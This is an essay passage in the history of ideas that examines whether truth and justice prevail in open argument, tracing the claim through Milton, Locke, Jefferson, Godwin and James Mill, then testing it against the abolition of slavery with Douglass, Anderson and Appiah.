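In 1641, shortly before going to war with Charles I, the English Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had policed printing. Pamphlets multiplied, and Parliament soon wanted controls of its own. In its order of 14 June 1643 (*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, British History Online), Parliament complained that people had set up so many private presses "in corners" that nobody could find them all. Nobody could now print or sell a book or pamphlet until a licenser had approved it and the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, had entered it in its register. The guild's officers could break locks, wreck unlicensed presses and arrest authors, printers and binders. The order also served the guild's commercial interests by banning anyone from reprinting books that belonged to the guild or its members.

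John Milton published a pamphlet in favour of divorce without a licence, and a preacher urged Parliament to burn it. Milton replied in November 1644 with *Areopagitica*, which, as the Free Speech Center notes, was also unlicensed. It takes the form of a speech to Parliament, and its title alludes to the Areopagus, the court that Aristotle admired for keeping speakers to the point.

Much of the pamphlet opposes licensing on grounds other than the strength of truth. Milton traces licensing to the Council of Trent and the Inquisition, which would embarrass a Protestant Parliament, though he admits that bad people can invent good things. He also argues that licensing doesn't work, and compares the censors to a man who tried to pen up crows by shutting his park gate. A royalist newspaper was attacking Parliament every week despite the order, and bad opinions also spread by conversation. To be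 consistent, he argues, Parliament would have to license dances, love songs and every village fiddler.

### What argument does for truth

One of Milton's arguments is that a belief is better held when it has been tested against its opposite. Since Adam ate the apple, he says, people have known good only by knowing evil, and "that which purifies us is trial, and trial is by what is contrary". He does not admire virtue that has never faced temptation. A man who believes something only because his pastor says so is "a heretic in the truth", even if what he believes is true. Milton's example is a rich merchant who finds religion too complicated and hires a clergyman to manage it for him. The clergyman dines and sleeps well at the merchant's house, and when he goes out at eight the next morning, the merchant's religion goes with him and the merchant trades all day without it.

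This is a reason to let people read false books, but not to expect them to reach true conclusions. If a perfect censor let through only true books, everyone might believe the truth, and Milton would still object that they held it lazily. He would presumably accept losing some souls to false books, since he says that God values the growth of one virtuous person above the restraint of ten vicious ones.

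Milton's second argument is about discovery. He says that truth came into the world whole with Christ, and that deceivers then cut it up and scattered it, as Typhon did to the god Osiris in Egyptian myth. Like Isis searching for Osiris, the friends of truth have been collecting the pieces ever since, and they will not have them all until Christ returns. Anyone who bans a new opinion may therefore be banning a missing piece. Milton compares the quarrelling sects of London to workmen cutting stone and timber for one temple, since each may hold something the others need. Ward and Pell would be in the same position if they had lost the deed and each remembered a different half of it. Milton also cites the scholar John Selden, who had argued that even errors help people to reach the truth quickly if they read and compare them.

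Milton then argues that the licensers will be ignorant or greedy, because able people will refuse a job that consists of reading endless bad manuscripts in bad handwriting. Even a good licenser has instructions to pass only what people already accept. Milton adds that nothing is more likely to be banned than truth, because prejudice and custom make a new truth look worse at first sight than many errors do.

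If he is right about that, a censor does more harm than one who rejects books at random. Suppose that 100 manuscripts each contain a new opinion, that 10 of these opinions are true, and that the licenser rejects the 60 manuscripts that look most absurd. If those include 8 of the 10 true ones, the 40 printed books contain 2 truths and 38 errors, and the share of truths has fallen from 10 per cent to 5.

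But readers have the same prejudices as licensers, so a new truth will look absurd to them too. Milton's best reply is that a reader who throws away a good book harms only himself, since somebody else can pick it up, while a licenser who rejects it stops everyone from reading it. He adds that whole ages often fail to recover a truth once people have rejected it. This is a strong argument for the comparative claim, that truth does better under open argument than under censorship. It doesn't support the claim that truth usually wins, and if anything it suggests that truth starts at a disadvantage.

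### "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse?"

The famous passage goes much further than this. Milton tells Parliament to let truth and falsehood grapple, and asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He imagines a man who has dug his findings out of a deep mine and challenges his opponents on an open plain, offering them the advantage of wind and sun. The opponents skulk, lay ambushes and guard a narrow bridge he has to cross. The bridge stands for licensing, and Milton implies that only people who expect to lose a fair argument would want it.

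Milton meant the question rhetorically, but he had already answered it earlier in the pamphlet. He writes that the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius was "perverted merely by the perusing of a nameless discourse written at Delft", which Arminius had picked up to refute. Arminius was learned, had the text in front of him and began on what Milton then considered the right side. Reading alone might not count as an open encounter, since nobody else was there to defend orthodoxy, but Arminius had set out to defend it himself. Milton's own views on salvation later moved close to those of Arminius. If the later Milton was right, truth had won at Delft, and the younger Milton had been mistaken about which side was right. To judge whether truth has won an argument, a person must first decide what is true, and may be as unreliable as the people arguing.

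Milton believed truth was strong because he believed God was behind it. He wrote that truth is "strong, next to the Almighty" and needs no stratagems or licensing. He thought God was beginning a new reformation and revealing it first to the English, as he believed God usually did. In his view, God reveals light gradually, so that human eyes can bear it, and raises up people of rare ability to carry on the work. If God chooses when a truth appears and who argues for it, we can expect it to win, but Milton gives readers who don't expect this help no other reason to think it will.

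Milton expects truth's complete victory only at the end of the world, when angels will separate the wheat from the weeds, which he says human beings cannot do. In the notation used earlier, p(t) approaches 1 only when t is past the end of human history. Parliament was deciding what to do about pamphlets in 1644, and needed to know p(t) for much smaller values of t.

Milton also says that if people bind truth, it changes shape like the sea god Proteus and speaks falsely, so a defeat under censorship doesn't count against his claim. This is fair, because he claimed only that truth wins in a *free* encounter. But by his own account, English presses had opened only recently, while Parliament was bringing down the bishops, so very little in the country's earlier history could have counted as a defeat.

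### What Milton would not tolerate

Milton asked for less freedom than his language suggests. "I mean not tolerated popery," he writes. He argues that Catholicism would wipe out every other religion and civil authority and so should be wiped out itself, though people should first try charitable means of winning back the weak and misled. He also says that no law can permit what is absolutely impious or evil. He wants tolerance for "neighbouring differences, or rather indifferences". He notes without criticism that Athenian magistrates burned the books of Protagoras, who had said he did not know whether the gods existed.

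Milton also accepts punishment after publication. He praises an earlier order that required printers to register their names, and for books that broke it and proved mischievous and libellous, he thinks "the fire and the executioner" would be the most effective remedy. Yet he had just said of falsehood that "her confuting is the best and surest suppressing". Samuel Johnson, in his life of Milton, said that leaving the press unlicensed because authors can be punished later was like sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. Milton's partial answer is that a licenser condemns a book in private before it is published, whereas everyone can read a published book and judge whether it deserved its punishment. This protects readers better than it protects authors, who may decide not to write for fear of punishment.

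Parliament didn't repeal the order. According to the introduction to Fordham's edition of *Areopagitica*, officials enforced licensing slackly while Cromwell's party was in power, the restored monarchy brought most of the old rules back, and they lapsed in 1694. The republic that executed Charles made Milton its secretary for foreign languages in 1649, and by 1651 he was himself licensing a government newspaper, *Mercurius Politicus*. In 1652 a committee of Parliament questioned him about approving a catechism that denied the Trinity. He reportedly replied that he had once published a tract against banning books and had acted on the same opinion.

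Scholars disagree about whether Milton was consistent. Leonard Levy, the historian of American press freedom, argued in *Legacy of Suppression* (1960) that Milton's tolerance stopped at opinions he hated, and criticized Milton's work as a licenser. Others think Milton seems inconsistent only if we read him as a modern liberal. John Illo, in *The Misreading of Milton* (1965), read the pamphlet as a demand for freedom within a Puritan revolution, which had no reason to extend that freedom to its enemies. The literary critic Stanley Fish, in *There's No Such Thing as Free Speech* (1994), treated the ban on popery as part of the argument rather than a lapse from it. He argued that people value free speech for the sake of something else and will refuse it to anyone who threatens that thing.

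The text mostly supports Illo and Fish. Milton wanted argument so that Protestants could complete the Reformation by their own judgment, and he saw Catholicism as a system for handing one's judgment to somebody else and forcing others to do the same. This reading also makes his record as a licenser look less bad, if he really approved a heretical catechism on principle. But it weakens what he says about truth. If falsehood always loses a free and open encounter, a Catholic pamphlet should lose one too, and Milton himself says it is hard to find an ignorant reader whom a Catholic book in English has converted without a priest to explain it. On the coherent reading, he claims only that truth wins among people who already agree on the fundamentals, which could still be false but is a much smaller claim than the one people quote.

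### Locke and the odds against rulers

Locke came to the question by answering the Christian case for religious persecution, which Goldie describes in *Locke on Religious Toleration*. St Augustine had read Christ's words "compel them to come in" as permission to force dissenters into the church, and clergymen were still preaching on the text in Locke's time. On this view, a Christian ruler had a duty to suppress error.

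Locke writes in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that "everyone is orthodox to himself". If the orthodox may use force, every ruler may, because every ruler thinks he is orthodox. In *Locke on Toleration*, Mack sets out the arguments that follow from this. Prison and torture cannot change what a person believes. Rulers are no more likely than their subjects to know the truth, and a ruler who suppresses dissent is less likely to know it than someone who lives where people can debate religion freely.

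Locke supports the point about rulers by looking at the world's religions. He says there is one true way to heaven, but princes disagree about what it is, so if people had to follow their prince, their salvation would depend on where they were born. Suppose ten countries of equal size each enforce a different religion. At most one of the ten religions is entirely true, so enforcement leads at most a tenth of the people to it. Open argument does better if it leads more than a tenth of them to the true religion. This reasoning doesn't rely on providence, and it can hold even if most people reason badly about religion.

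Locke's direct claim about truth is only that it "would do well enough" if people left it to shift for itself. He says it has seldom had much help from powerful men, who rarely know it and more rarely welcome it. He adds that errors win through borrowed force, while truth has to enter the mind by its own light. He doesn't say how strong that light is or claim that truth always wins.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, found a gap in this argument in 1690. He agreed that force cannot produce a belief directly, but thought it could make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Courts do something like this when they compel jurors to sit through both sides of a case. If Orr refuses to hear Ward at all, a fine might well help the truth prevail. Locke replied that every ruler would use the fine to send people to hear his own clergy, which brings back the problem of the ten countries.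 That is a good reply to seventeenth-century princes, but it is weaker against a judge who makes a jury listen to everyone, and it doesn't show that truth needs no help of any kind. Locke himself refused toleration to atheists and to people whose religion put them under the protection of a foreign prince.

### Jefferson's condition

Thomas Jefferson drafted the Virginia Statute for Religious Freedom in 1777, when the state still had an established church, and the legislature passed it in 1786. The statute freed people from having to attend or pay for any form of worship. In the preamble, Jefferson gives reasons for this, including that "truth is great and will prevail if left to herself". This adapts the people's shout in 1 Esdras, putting it in the future tense and adding a condition. He adds that truth is a sufficient opponent of error and has nothing to fear from the conflict "unless by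 human interposition disarmed of ...".

The document still starts from the premise that God created the mind free, but he no longer intervenes in the argument by sending light or choosing speakers. He made minds that respond to reasons, and truth's weapons are "natural". Jefferson wrote more bluntly in his *Notes on the State of Virginia* that only error needs the support of government and that truth can stand by itself.

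Whether the claim can be tested depends on what "human interposition" means. If it covers any human meddling, no defeat of truth could refute the claim, because someone has always interfered with the debate, for example by bribing an editor, bullying a preacher or owning the only press in town. If it covers only laws that forbid people to contradict an opinion, we can check for it before we know which side has won. The narrower reading fits the next words of the preamble better, that errors cease to be dangerous when it is permitted freely to contradict them. On that reading, a country that allowed free contradiction and still suffered badly from an error would show that the claim is false.

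The word "dangerous" also makes Jefferson's claim weaker. An error may be harmless because nobody believes it, or because its believers can't act on it while their neighbours are free to argue back. A state with many small sects, none able to persecute the others, would satisfy Jefferson even if every sect was wrong about God.

Jefferson was less confident about newspapers after they had spent years attacking him. In a letter of 1807, while he was president, he wrote that nothing in a newspaper could now be believed, and that even truth became suspicious when it appeared in one. The law still left people free to argue and reply, but readers had stopped trusting any of the speakers, which is what Diodotus said had happened to the Athenians.

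### Godwin and "adequately communicated"

William Godwin trained as a minister but lost his faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) calls him the founder of philosophical anarchism. He thought government would become unnecessary as knowledge spread through private judgment and candid public discussion, a prediction that depended on truth winning completely and without God's help.

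Godwin, in *Political Justice* (1793), tries to get this result from an analysis of action. When I pour a glass of wine on purpose, I do it because I foresee some result, such as the taste or the good humour of the company, and judge it to be desirable. Every voluntary action therefore depends on an opinion, even if the opinion lasts only a moment, as a drunkard's may. Opinions can be true or false, and argument can correct the false ones. From this he draws five conclusions, which I take here from the revised text of 1798:

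 sound reasoning and truth, when adequately communicated, must always beat error; they can be so communicated; truth is omnipotent; vice and moral weakness are not invincible; and human beings can go on improving for ever.

This is the guarantee claim, and it covers justice as well as truth. If people do wrong only because they have a false opinion about what is good, then persuading them of the truth also makes them behave well.

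Godwin says the first conclusion is so evident that he need only state it. It is evident because by "adequately communicated" he means that the listener has distinctly apprehended the truth. Someone who has distinctly apprehended that the line follows the hedge, and why, is unlikely to vote for the ditch. If Orr votes for the ditch anyway, he can't have apprehended it distinctly. No outcome of an argument could count against this conclusion, and it doesn't show how often people who hear the truth come to believe it.

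The argument then depends on the second conclusion, that people can communicate truth this well. Godwin admits that it may take many conversations. His ideal speaker has mastered the subject, and is pleasant enough to win goodwill and energetic enough to hold attention. Godwin thinks every prejudice rests on some proposition and every false proposition can be refuted, so the speaker takes the propositions one at a time and goes back over any point still in doubt. If the speaker fails, in Godwin's view, he was "not sufficiently laborious, patient and clear". Godwin also says that a listener who cannot follow an inference even in the plainest terms does not strictly belong to the human species.

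Aristotle, on the usual reading, blamed the speakers when truth lost. Godwin can also blame the listener or the shortness of the conversation. He could have made his claim testable by saying how long a patient expert should need, but he doesn't. He also assumes that only the side arguing for the truth is patient. Suppose Pell is as pleasant and tireless as Ward and also goes back over every doubtful point. Godwin would say that truth can follow sophistry through its mazes and strip off its disguise. Perhaps it can, but Orr has to decide at some point, and he may decide before Ward has exposed Pell's sophistry.

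One of Godwin's own examples casts doubt on the claim about prejudice. He describes a man who goes to church partly for reasons he has forgotten, partly to please his neighbours, and partly because it feels awkward to break a habit his parents taught him. A speaker can recover the forgotten reasons and refute them, but he can't refute the awkwardness, because it isn't a proposition.

Godwin relies on converts to spread truth from one listener to the whole world. He holds that each one persuades others and that a properly informed convert hardly ever goes back, whereas error keeps losing its supporters. A simple model shows how much his argument depends on converts staying loyal. Let T be the share of people who hold a truth. Suppose that each of them wins over others at a yearly rate of c(1 − T), which falls as fewer people remain to be won, and that a fraction r of them lapse each year.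 The share stops growing when c(1 − T) = r, or T = 1 − r/c. If nobody lapses, T rises to 1 however small c is, and Godwin's guarantee holds. If c is 10 per cent and r is 2 per cent, the truth stops spreading at 80 per cent of the population. If r is larger than c, the truth dies out.

Godwin gives examples of truths that might have died out. Early in the eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke and William Whiston attacked the doctrine of the Trinity, and Anthony Collins and Thomas Woolston attacked Christian revelation. Godwin hints that they had the better of the argument, yet fifty years later hardly a trace of the controversy remained. He says that government policy, rich salaries and "sinister motives" can distract people and make the worse reason pass for the better, which is the old charge against the sophists. He thinks the truth may re-emerge later, but only if no comet destroys the human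 race, no new Attila destroys civilisation and the books survive.

These concessions make the guarantee much weaker. A comet is a fair exception, because it is rare and we would notice it. But salaries and sinister motives are present in nearly every dispute that matters, so a claim that excludes them covers very little of history. The remaining claim is that a patient expert can usually persuade a willing listener who has nothing to gain from the error, which is plausible and could be tested.

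Godwin later weakened his claim that people who know the truth will act on it. Gough Thomas, in *William Godwin*, says that Godwin assumed in the first edition of *Political Justice* that people intrinsically want to do what is right. In the second edition, Godwin accepted that the right answer to a moral question is much harder to find than he had suggested, and that reasoning doesn't move people to act unless they care about the outcome. The second concession matters most for justice, because a slave owner might lose the argument, admit it and keep his slaves.

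### James Mill: evidence and the greater number

James Mill, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, wrote for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His essay on the press was first published in 1821, according to the Online Library of Liberty's *Mill on Politics & Society*. *Liberty of the Press* begins its case for free discussion by arguing that nobody can safely choose who should guide everyone else's opinions. Wise people would be the best guides, but wisdom has no sure outward marks, the people who need guidance are badly placed to pick their guides, and rulers would pick guides who helped them rob the public. Mill concludes that everyone must be free to speak, and that just and unjust criticism of the government must be equally legal.

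So far this is the comparative claim, and like Locke's argument it rests on distrust of rulers. But James Mill also needs the public to judge well once it has heard everything, or free criticism would not produce good government. He therefore says that when people present different conclusions and their evidence "with equal care and with equal skill", it is morally certain that the greater number will judge rightly, because the strongest evidence will make the strongest impression. He also says that people naturally embrace the truth when they have no motive to prefer an error, especially if someone explains it in a way they can understand.

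In this theory, truth prevails because people respond to evidence, rather than through providence, and because the few who go wrong are outnumbered. The theory suits politics because Mill thinks that bad government sacrifices the many to the few, so only a minority has an interest in being wrong about it.

He says that everything depends on this proposition and that the evidence for it is happily very clear. His evidence is a series of quotations from Pascal, Locke, Montesquieu, Burke, Johnson and others, including one that James Harrington took from Machiavelli, who took it from Cicero. Several come from people who were in a dispute and were sure they were right. William Chillingworth, defending Protestantism, says that refuting his opponent was easy because he was pleading for truth. Pascal, a Catholic, tells the Jesuits that he has truth on his side. Such remarks are good evidence that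 people who think they have the truth feel that it gives them an advantage.

The condition of equal skill also makes the claim weaker than it looks. In the formula from the previous section, the odds that the true side wins are k × (a/b), where a and b are the skills of the two advocates. When a and b are equal, the odds are simply k, so James Mill is claiming that k is above 1, which is truth's advantage and not the tendency claim. If k is 1.5, truth loses more often than it wins when the other side is more than 1.5 times as skilled. Mill expects rulers to use every possible artifice to stop people from complaining, and rulers can afford good writers, so equal skill is least likely in the disputes he cared about most.

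His version is still easier to test than Godwin's. Someone could find two equally skilled advocates and a question on which the audience has nothing to gain, then count the votes. But if truth lost, a defender of the theory could nearly always explain the result by finding a motive that "attached" people to their error. In *Speech, truth and liberty*, Niesen criticises the theory for relying on majorities to identify the truth and for naive optimism about progress. Niesen finds the same faults in the early writings of Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, who later denied that truth has any power of its own to prevail.

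James Mill trusted open argument less when someone's reputation was at stake. He wanted the law to punish false statements of fact about private people, and to make the slanderer publish the court's finding wherever he had published the slander. But he saw that some people might still believe the slander, and he allowed only two explanations. Either the public had evidence that the judge never saw, or it was in a state of "gross ignorance and imbecility" and formed opinions against the evidence, in which case the legislature was to blame for not educating it. Socrates' jurors, who had heard the stories about him since childhood, would fit the second explanation. If we may exclude every public of that kind, the claim that the strongest evidence persuades the greater number is true only of people who already form their opinions from evidence.

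## Slavery and whether argument made justice prevail

Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that truth could stand by itself. In the same book, he argued against freeing Virginia's slaves, nearly two hundred of whom worked for him. Mercier and Sperber (2017), in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, use him as an example of a brilliant man who used reasoning to make excuses. He predicted a race war and claimed that black people were inferior in looks, feeling and foresight. He wrote both that they needed less sleep than whites and that they were more inclined to sleep.

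The dispute over slavery is the best-documented test of the claim that justice prevails in argument. People argued about it in print for generations, and almost everyone now agrees which side was right. But they also fought over it with boycotts, revolts and armies, so it is hard to tell how much argument contributed to the result.

### What each side argued, and who could speak

In 1787, Thomas Clarkson, William Wilberforce and others began an organised campaign in Britain against the slave trade, which shipped captives from Africa to the colonies. They expected slavery itself to decline once the trade stopped. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), Britain was full of pamphlets, poems and sermons about the trade, and people of every class were boycotting slave-grown sugar. Campaigners also circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people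 packed into its hold.

The slave trade's defenders mostly avoided the question of justice. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, says they argued instead that Britain's economy depended on the trade. An older moral defence held that slaves were prisoners from a just war whose captors had spared their lives, but the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that by the mid-eighteenth century people had come to regard this as a ridiculous and convenient fiction.

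In the United States, slavery's defenders argued that it was just. Many of the country's most eloquent clergymen taught that God had ordained it, as the orator Frederick Douglass complained in *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?* (1852). Others said that black people were naturally inferior, or that slaves were better off than northern wage workers, whose employers dismissed them in a recession.

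The American argument was also less open. In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery "without being debated, printed, read or referred" (quoted by DocsTeach, a teaching site). It renewed this "gag rule" in each Congress and in 1840 refused to accept such petitions at all. Supporters of slavery also kept abolitionist literature from reaching the southern states, according to Constituting America's *Freedom Of Speech Within Congressional Debates*. But the Senate did not adopt a gag, and abolitionists could publish and speak in the North. John Quincy Adams, a former president, kept trying to read petitions aloud in the House. According to the National Archives account, northern members gradually accepted his argument that stifling petitions was wrong whatever one thought of slavery. The House repealed the rule in 1844 by 108 votes to 80 (Gruberg,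 2009, *Gag Rule in Congress*).

Both countries almost entirely excluded enslaved people, who had the most at stake, from the debate. Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. In Britain, the former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano published books and campaigned, but nearly all the petitioners and boycotters were white. Brown says that the leading abolitionists, who argued on behalf of enslaved people, never really asked them what they wanted for themselves.

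### How much argument achieved

The British campaign is the best evidence that argument mattered. The House of Commons passed a measure against the slave trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament did not outlaw the trade until 1807. In the last months of the campaign against slavery itself, 1.5 million people signed petitions. In 1833 Parliament passed an act that freed about 800,000 people in the colonies.

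Research from the 1970s onward showed that the British slave system was still expanding when Parliament ended the trade, and that slave plantations in the New World reached their greatest economic importance afterwards. So the campaigners beat a profitable industry, which is what we would expect if being right had helped them. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, had persuaded a generation of historians with his argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, explains in The New York Review of Books why most historians have since abandoned that view. He adds that it is hard to believe simple benevolence explains abolition, because the same politicians were unmoved by the starving Irish and by children working in mines.

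The victory was also incomplete. Parliament compensated the owners and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to work for another four years as unpaid "apprentices". Not every emancipation depended on persuading a legislature. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and by 1804 had founded the republic of Haiti. HistPhil also counts resistance by enslaved people among the causes of British abolition.

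Slavery ended in the United States in 1865 after a civil war, but argument had some part in ending it. The political philosopher John Rawls, quoted in *Deliberation and Emancipation* (Yaure 2018), thought there was no better example of the force of public reason than Abraham Lincoln's debates with Senator Stephen Douglas in 1858. Lincoln lost that year's Senate election but won the presidency two years later, and southern states left the Union. Argument may have persuaded enough northern voters to stop slavery from spreading, but it did not persuade the slaveholders, who would not accept the result.

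Britain, where the argument over slavery was more open, abolished it by statute, while America needed a war to end it. This contrast gives some support to the claim that justice is more likely to prevail under open argument than under censorship. But British slavery was an ocean away from most British voters, while American slaveholders sat in Congress and governed half the states. They would probably have fought to keep their slaves even if abolitionist pamphlets had circulated freely in the South.

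Even where argument convinced people, they often did nothing. Brown finds many eighteenth-century Britons who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and then went on with their lives. When Godwin claimed that truth must win, he assumed that people act on what they know to be right. In Brown's view they seldom do. British opposition to slavery became a movement, he argues, only when the quarrel with the American colonies gave each side a reason to accuse the other of slavery.

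### Why Douglass refused to argue

Douglass had escaped from slavery and largely taught himself to read. On 5 July 1852 he spoke to an antislavery society in Rochester, New York, before a mostly white audience. He imagined a listener advising him to argue more and denounce less, and asked which point still needed an argument. Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which it would execute a black man, and only two of these carried the same penalty for a white man. Since nobody makes such laws for cattle, Douglass argued, the slaveholders had already admitted that slaves were responsible human beings. He added that Americans had already declared that a man owned his own body, and that every man knew slavery was wrong for himself.

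Douglass concluded that "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed" because his audience did not lack information. If Orr has read the deed and still rules for Pell because Pell has promised him half the strip, Ward gains nothing by reading it to him again and might do better to shame him in front of the village.

Although Douglass said he wouldn't argue, he did, refusing to debate only whether slavery was wrong. His point about Virginia's laws starts from something his listeners accepted and leads to a conclusion many of them would rather have avoided, as Aristotle advised. Later in the speech he argued that the Constitution was not a proslavery document, since it never mentions slaves, and nobody would write a deed giving Rochester land without mentioning land. He ended hopefully, saying that steamships and telegraphs would make abuses impossible to hide.

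Irony of this kind helps the just side only if the audience already holds the right principles. It hurt Douglass's listeners because they had just celebrated the Declaration of Independence. Someone who thought the Declaration was wrong about equality could have listened comfortably.

Yaure finds a further reason for refusing to debate in the writings of Douglass and another black abolitionist, Martin Delany. On this view, debating slavery's defenders could strengthen their position. Anyone who agrees to debate whether black people are inferior concedes that they might be, and the side with power can then manufacture evidence, for example by forbidding slaves to read and then citing their ignorance. In the formula used earlier, truth's contribution k can fall below 1 if one side controls what evidence exists. The question also affects who may speak, because if black people's standing is in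 doubt, their opponents can object that letting a black speaker take part as an equal assumes the answer.

In an 1852 book, Delany spent about a hundred pages listing what black soldiers, authors, farmers and businesspeople had contributed to the country. He then reprinted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. As Douglass told his audience, the law paid a judge ten dollars for sending an alleged runaway into slavery and five for releasing him, and barred the judge from hearing the man's testimony. Yaure thinks Delany was showing that if this much evidence had not won black Americans their rights, no evidence of that kind could.

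That goes too far, because the act was part of a bargain between North and South and so is a poor guide to how an open-minded reader would have judged Delany's list. Douglass wrote in 1855 that slavery was on trial before public opinion and that any facts about it were welcome. Yaure allows for this by presenting the refusal to argue as one strategy Douglass tried, not as his only view. But the point about manufactured evidence still holds, and it applies to any argument in which one side governs the other.

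### Anderson: the powerful argue badly

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, thinks argument about slavery went wrong because the people arguing had unchecked power over others, and such people tend to confuse what is right with what they want. Her example is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. In an interview on the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she points out that he wanted women to have equal rights at once but most slaves to wait decades for theirs. Tam adds that Condorcet imagined freed slaves forming vengeful mobs, yet trusted masters he considered tyrants and murderers to teach slaves how to use freedom. Wilberforce similarly wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, according to the Acton Institute.

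Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, argues that such errors were corrected by "contention", which includes argument but also lawsuits, protest and revolution. Contention works partly by force, since powerful people listen better when they cannot carry on as usual. It also supplies evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to become slaves, which counted against the slaveholders' lengthy claims that slaves were happier than northern workers.

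In this example, argument and action seem less opposed than Anderson sometimes suggests. An escape became a reason against slavery when somebody pointed out what it implied, and it favoured the abolitionists because the slaveholders' claim was false. The runaways gave them evidence, as the buried boundary stone did for Ward.

Anderson also thinks societies learn from "experiments in living", in which people try a new practice and see whether everyone affected can accept it. After emancipation, many whites noticed that freed people worked shorter hours and grew less sugar, and concluded that they were lazy. The freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that their disputes with employers shaped how people came to understand freedom. The same experiment therefore seemed to support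 opposite conclusions until former slaves could help interpret it.

Tam objects that in Britain, one of Anderson's main cases, the oppressed did not take part directly and as equals, as her remedy requires. Slaves had also rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone cannot explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807. Anderson could accept both points and reply that British abolition was the kind of flawed result her theory predicts, since it left people in unpaid apprenticeships.

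A harder problem is that large, committed movements can also form behind unjust causes. Anderson says in the interview that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against a practice, this is very strong evidence that it is wrong. Hundreds of thousands of white southerners later organised, fought and died for a government that protected slavery. She would presumably answer that what counts is resistance by the people who bear the burden of a practice, not by those who profit from it. This distinction is sensible, but to apply it we must already know something about who is wronging whom.

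### Appiah: honour and old arguments

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling in Britain, of footbinding in China and of British slavery. He found that in each case people had known the arguments against the practice long before they gave it up. He says it did not seem to him that people "were bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted by Barnes & Noble). He argues that honour moved them, which he defined for Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. Britons felt ashamed that a nation proud of its liberty traded in slaves, especially when American rebels pointed this out. Industrial towns competed to send the largest petitions. Working people wanted respect for manual labour and resented slavery for making it a mark of disgrace.

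Tam largely agrees and explains the mechanism through social norms. Members of a group feel they owe it to one another to keep to the group's standards, and this feeling can override what each privately thinks is right. On this account, most Britons knew slavery was evil but thought of the trade as something the nation did for its prosperity. The abolitionists succeeded by giving them a different idea of what Britain should be proud of.

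Critics think Appiah uses honour to explain too much. Krause (2011), in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, says that honour properly includes living up to a principle, while many of Appiah's examples show only a worry about reputation. Davis objects in The New York Review of Books that the moral arguments were changing. Almost everyone had accepted slavery for millennia, and even Locke defended it in the New World. The Quakers, who later led the campaign against it, remained deeply involved in owning and trading slaves until about 1760. Large numbers of people first encountered antislavery arguments late in the eighteenth century, and the first antislavery societies date from 1775.

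Appiah and Davis are partly talking about different things. A few writers opposed slavery early. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for abolition in the 1570s and António Vieira in the 1650s. But their arguments were known to scholars before they reached the public, and once they did reach the public, Britain outlawed the slave trade within a few decades. The view that argument mattered fits Davis's chronology better than it fits Appiah's summary.

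Honour also does not inherently favour justice. Davis notes that Appiah never mentions the American South's strong culture of honour, which coexisted with slavery until the Civil War. Britons' sense of honour led them to support the slave trade while they prided themselves on wealth, and to oppose it once they prided themselves on humanity. They had to be persuaded that a humane nation could not trade in slaves, most likely by argument.

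Even people who thought slavery evil could be open to argument. Before 1787, Tam says, the British public considered the slave trade a *necessary* evil, and evidence can undermine a claim of necessity. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1970s experiment that suggests why this might matter. Students chose between two seats, one of them next to a person with a disability. When the seats faced different films, the students claimed to prefer whichever film let them avoid that person. When both seats faced the same film, they were much less likely to avoid the person. Refuting an excuse may work like showing the same film, since people must then either do the right thing or do wrong without a justification. George Washington freed his slaves in his will and Benjamin Franklin freed his while he was alive, but Jefferson kept finding excuses not to free his.

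### Whether we only think justice won because it won

Almost everyone who now calls abolition a victory for justice grew up after the abolitionists had won. If the slaveholders had won, their descendants might be calling the survival of slavery a victory for justice. Anderson raised this problem in a 2014 lecture, asking how we can know "in a non-question-begging way" that our morals have improved.

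She answers by judging the method rather than the result. We trust a drug trial more when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug, because this removes a source of bias whatever the trial finds. In the same way, she says, we should trust a moral conclusion more when the people it affects have helped to reach it. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, reply that this method already assumes that all human beings have equal moral standing. A slaveholder who denied that would see no more reason to consult his slaves than to consult his horses. Belief in equal standing became widespread only recently, so its spread is one of the changes that Anderson needs to show was an improvement.

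Blunden and Lane offer a different defence of equal standing. They argue that norms covering everyone help large numbers of strangers to cooperate, and do so best when people value the norms for their own sake. They say this gives a reason for confidence in equality but does not prove it. The reason is limited, because whipping also got large numbers of people to work together in plantation societies. This counts as a failure of cooperation only if the slaves are among the people whose cooperation matters.

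Mercier and Sperber face the same difficulty in looking for evidence that argument improves moral judgment. They cite an experiment by Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen, who asked nine-year-olds whether John, who broke six cups by accident, was naughtier than David, who broke one while trying to take sweets. Most said John was. But when children who disagreed discussed the question in pairs, they were five times more likely to settle on David. This counts as progress because adults agree that David was naughtier. With slavery, we have only our own moral views to judge whether people's opinions improved.

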